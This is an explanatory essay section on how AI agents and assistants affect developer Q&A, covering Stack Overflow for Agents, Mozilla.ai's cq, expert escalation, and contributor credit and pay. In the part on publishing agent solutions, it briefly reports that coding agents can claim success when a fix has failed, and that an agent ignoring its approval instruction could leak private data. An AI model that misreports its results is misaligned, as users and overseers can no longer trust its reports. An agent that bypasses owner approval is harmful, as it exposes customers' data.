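Using several different models is cheaper than asking more people, but the models' errors overlap so much that the benefit may be small. Galanis's experiment provides some further evidence, since four of its twelve January teams mixed models of different ability. Greater differences in ability had no clear effect on average accuracy or on accuracy in the typical market, but they slightly reduced errors in the least accurate markets. The comparison did not measure whether the models made different kinds of mistake, which matters more for pooling. Someone also has to pay for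 the extra answers and decide what to do when they conflict.

### Publishing what agents work out

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, now solve many problems that programmers would once have posted online. Stack Overflow (2026) imagines an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes working around a software change and loses the solution when its session ends. Another agent in London had solved the same problem five minutes earlier, but the first agent had no information about it.

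In June 2026, the company launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a site where agents can share such solutions. It is meant to work like this:

1. An agent searches the site before it starts on an unfamiliar problem.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows it to the person it works for, who can approve it for publication.
3. Other agents and developers who try the solution report whether it worked, what they had to change and under what conditions.
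4. Their reports stay with the post, so later users can compare what people and agents have tried.

Agents can also post problems they have failed to solve. The design could therefore restore much of what the group lost when Mara asked in private: a searchable record, shared checking, competing answers and a list of unsolved problems. Agents earn reputation by checking solutions rather than posting them, and an agent's record affects its owner's standing. These rules should discourage people from flooding the site with untested answers.

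InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) describes cq, a similar open-source project from Mozilla.ai. According to Mozilla.ai's *cq*, an agent checks a shared collection of lessons before work such as connecting to an unfamiliar service. A later version, described in *cq exchange*, has public and private areas, so a company can share some lessons and keep others to itself.

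There is little evidence so far about how well these systems work. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that the rate at which people created agents on the site rose to as much as ten times its earlier level, helped by a ChatGPT plugin. The increase could still be small if the earlier rate was very low. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* reports that agents use short lessons and reusable designs more than questions and answers. Neither source shows whether agents that use the site make fewer mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving the same recent software problems to agents with and without access to it.

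Goncalovelosa warns that agents can report success when a solution has failed, so their checks may be less reliable than they seem. A report is good evidence if the agent ran a proper test. But if ten agents use the same model and merely judge that the code looks right, they may all miss the same security hole, and their ten reports would be little better evidence than one.

Privacy depends on the person who approves the post. A post about a bug can include everything the agent tried, which might reveal a customer's data or an employer's plans. InfoQ reports that a person must approve a post before it is published. According to Stack Overflow's announcement, a file instructs the agent to show its draft to its owner. If that file is the only safeguard, an agent that ignored it could publish private material. Even if approval is compulsory, owners must spend time reading drafts, and some will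 approve them without looking closely.

Members of the original site disliked the idea. When goncalovelosa checked, the announcement on Stack Overflow's discussion forum had a score of −48, and all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, a member asked how the company would make money from agents, which don't look at advertisements. Others complained that the company's own terms of service banned AI agents and that the new posts lacked the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the old ones. Without such a licence, the company could let people read a post for free but still control what they did with it.

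### Sending difficult questions to people

An assistant could answer routine questions itself and pass new or disputed ones to experts. This would keep people answering questions where they still know more than the AI, and spare experts from repeating themselves.

*Beyond AI advice* provides some evidence for this, because its second person sees only the cases on which the first person and the AI disagree, a role that suits scarce experts. In five of the datasets, the researchers could sort people by their accuracy without AI. When the first person was of middling ability and someone from the most accurate third settled the disagreements, the joint decisions were 9.7 points more accurate than the first person's own decisions with AI advice. They were 3.3 points less accurate when someone from the least accurate third settled the disagreements.

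Stack Overflow sells companies a similar service called Stack Internal. In a statement that Slashdot quotes, it describes the product as a store of company knowledge for employees and AI agents, with specialists brought in when an answer needs checking. If a specialist corrects an answer there, the company's staff and agents benefit, but outsiders with the same problem don't unless someone publishes the correction.

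This design fails when nobody notices that a question is difficult. In the earlier example with 70% and 80% accuracy, the first person and the AI are both wrong in 6% of cases, and no expert sees those cases. New problems are especially risky because an assistant that learned the library's old default may confidently give it to Mara. A forum had the opposite problem because it showed experts every question and relied on them to find the interesting ones.

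Experts also have to be available and willing to answer. When Stack Overflow announced its OverflowAI tools in 2023, it told users that its community was "readily available to fill in the gaps", but many of the people who might have done so have since left.

### Crediting and paying contributors

Contributors have less reason to answer questions if an assistant's users never see their names or vote for their work. In April 2023, Stack Overflow's chief executive wrote that the company wanted AI models that rewarded the people who contributed. The company announced OverflowAI three months later, and in 2025 it introduced AI Assist, which lets people search its archive in ordinary language.

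Stack Overflow also began selling access to its archive. Under a 2024 agreement, OpenAI could use the site's posts to train its models, and the two companies promised that ChatGPT would credit the site's content. Google made a similar deal. Contributors had published their posts under a licence that requires credit, but a model trained on millions of posts can't easily show which ones an answer came from.

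Scholtz and colleagues studied the reaction to four announcements on the site's discussion forum. The announcement of the OpenAI deal received a net score of −1,065, and the announcement of the Google deal received −459. They also read 81 influential posts by established members. Among posts about credit, 98% of reactions were negative, and among those about pay, 99% were. One member wrote, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free." Others objected that nobody had asked for their consent.

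The OpenAI deal was meant to make AI answers more reliable, but it led some members to delete or scramble their own answers, which the AI answers drew on. Moderators had to restore the originals. A few members changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI.

We can't infer from these posts what most contributors thought, because people who are angry about an announcement are more likely to reply to it. Scholtz and colleagues also don't claim that the deals caused people to leave. They recommend involving contributors in decisions about such deals, crediting them and letting them refuse to have their work used for training. Their model for consent is Mozilla's Common Voice project, where volunteers donate speech recordings and can opt out.

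Crediting contributors costs less than paying them. An assistant could link to the posts it used and let readers thank the people who wrote them, though many readers would never follow the links. In September 2026, Stack Overflow brought back Developer Story, a profile that lets members show employers their contributions. This may attract people looking for work, but it won't help much if employers stop valuing forum answers.

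Payment could do more if it went toward new answers. Suppose that AI companies paid contributors $50 million a year. Splitting that equally among the 58 million posts that OverflowAI drew on would give less than a dollar per post, and would reward people for answers they had already written. The same money could buy 500,000 new answers at $100 each, more than four for every question that people asked on the site in 2025.

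A $100 fee would also tempt people to submit answers that an AI wrote in seconds. The buyer would then have to pay someone to check them, and a good checker would need to know nearly as much as the expert the fee was meant for.
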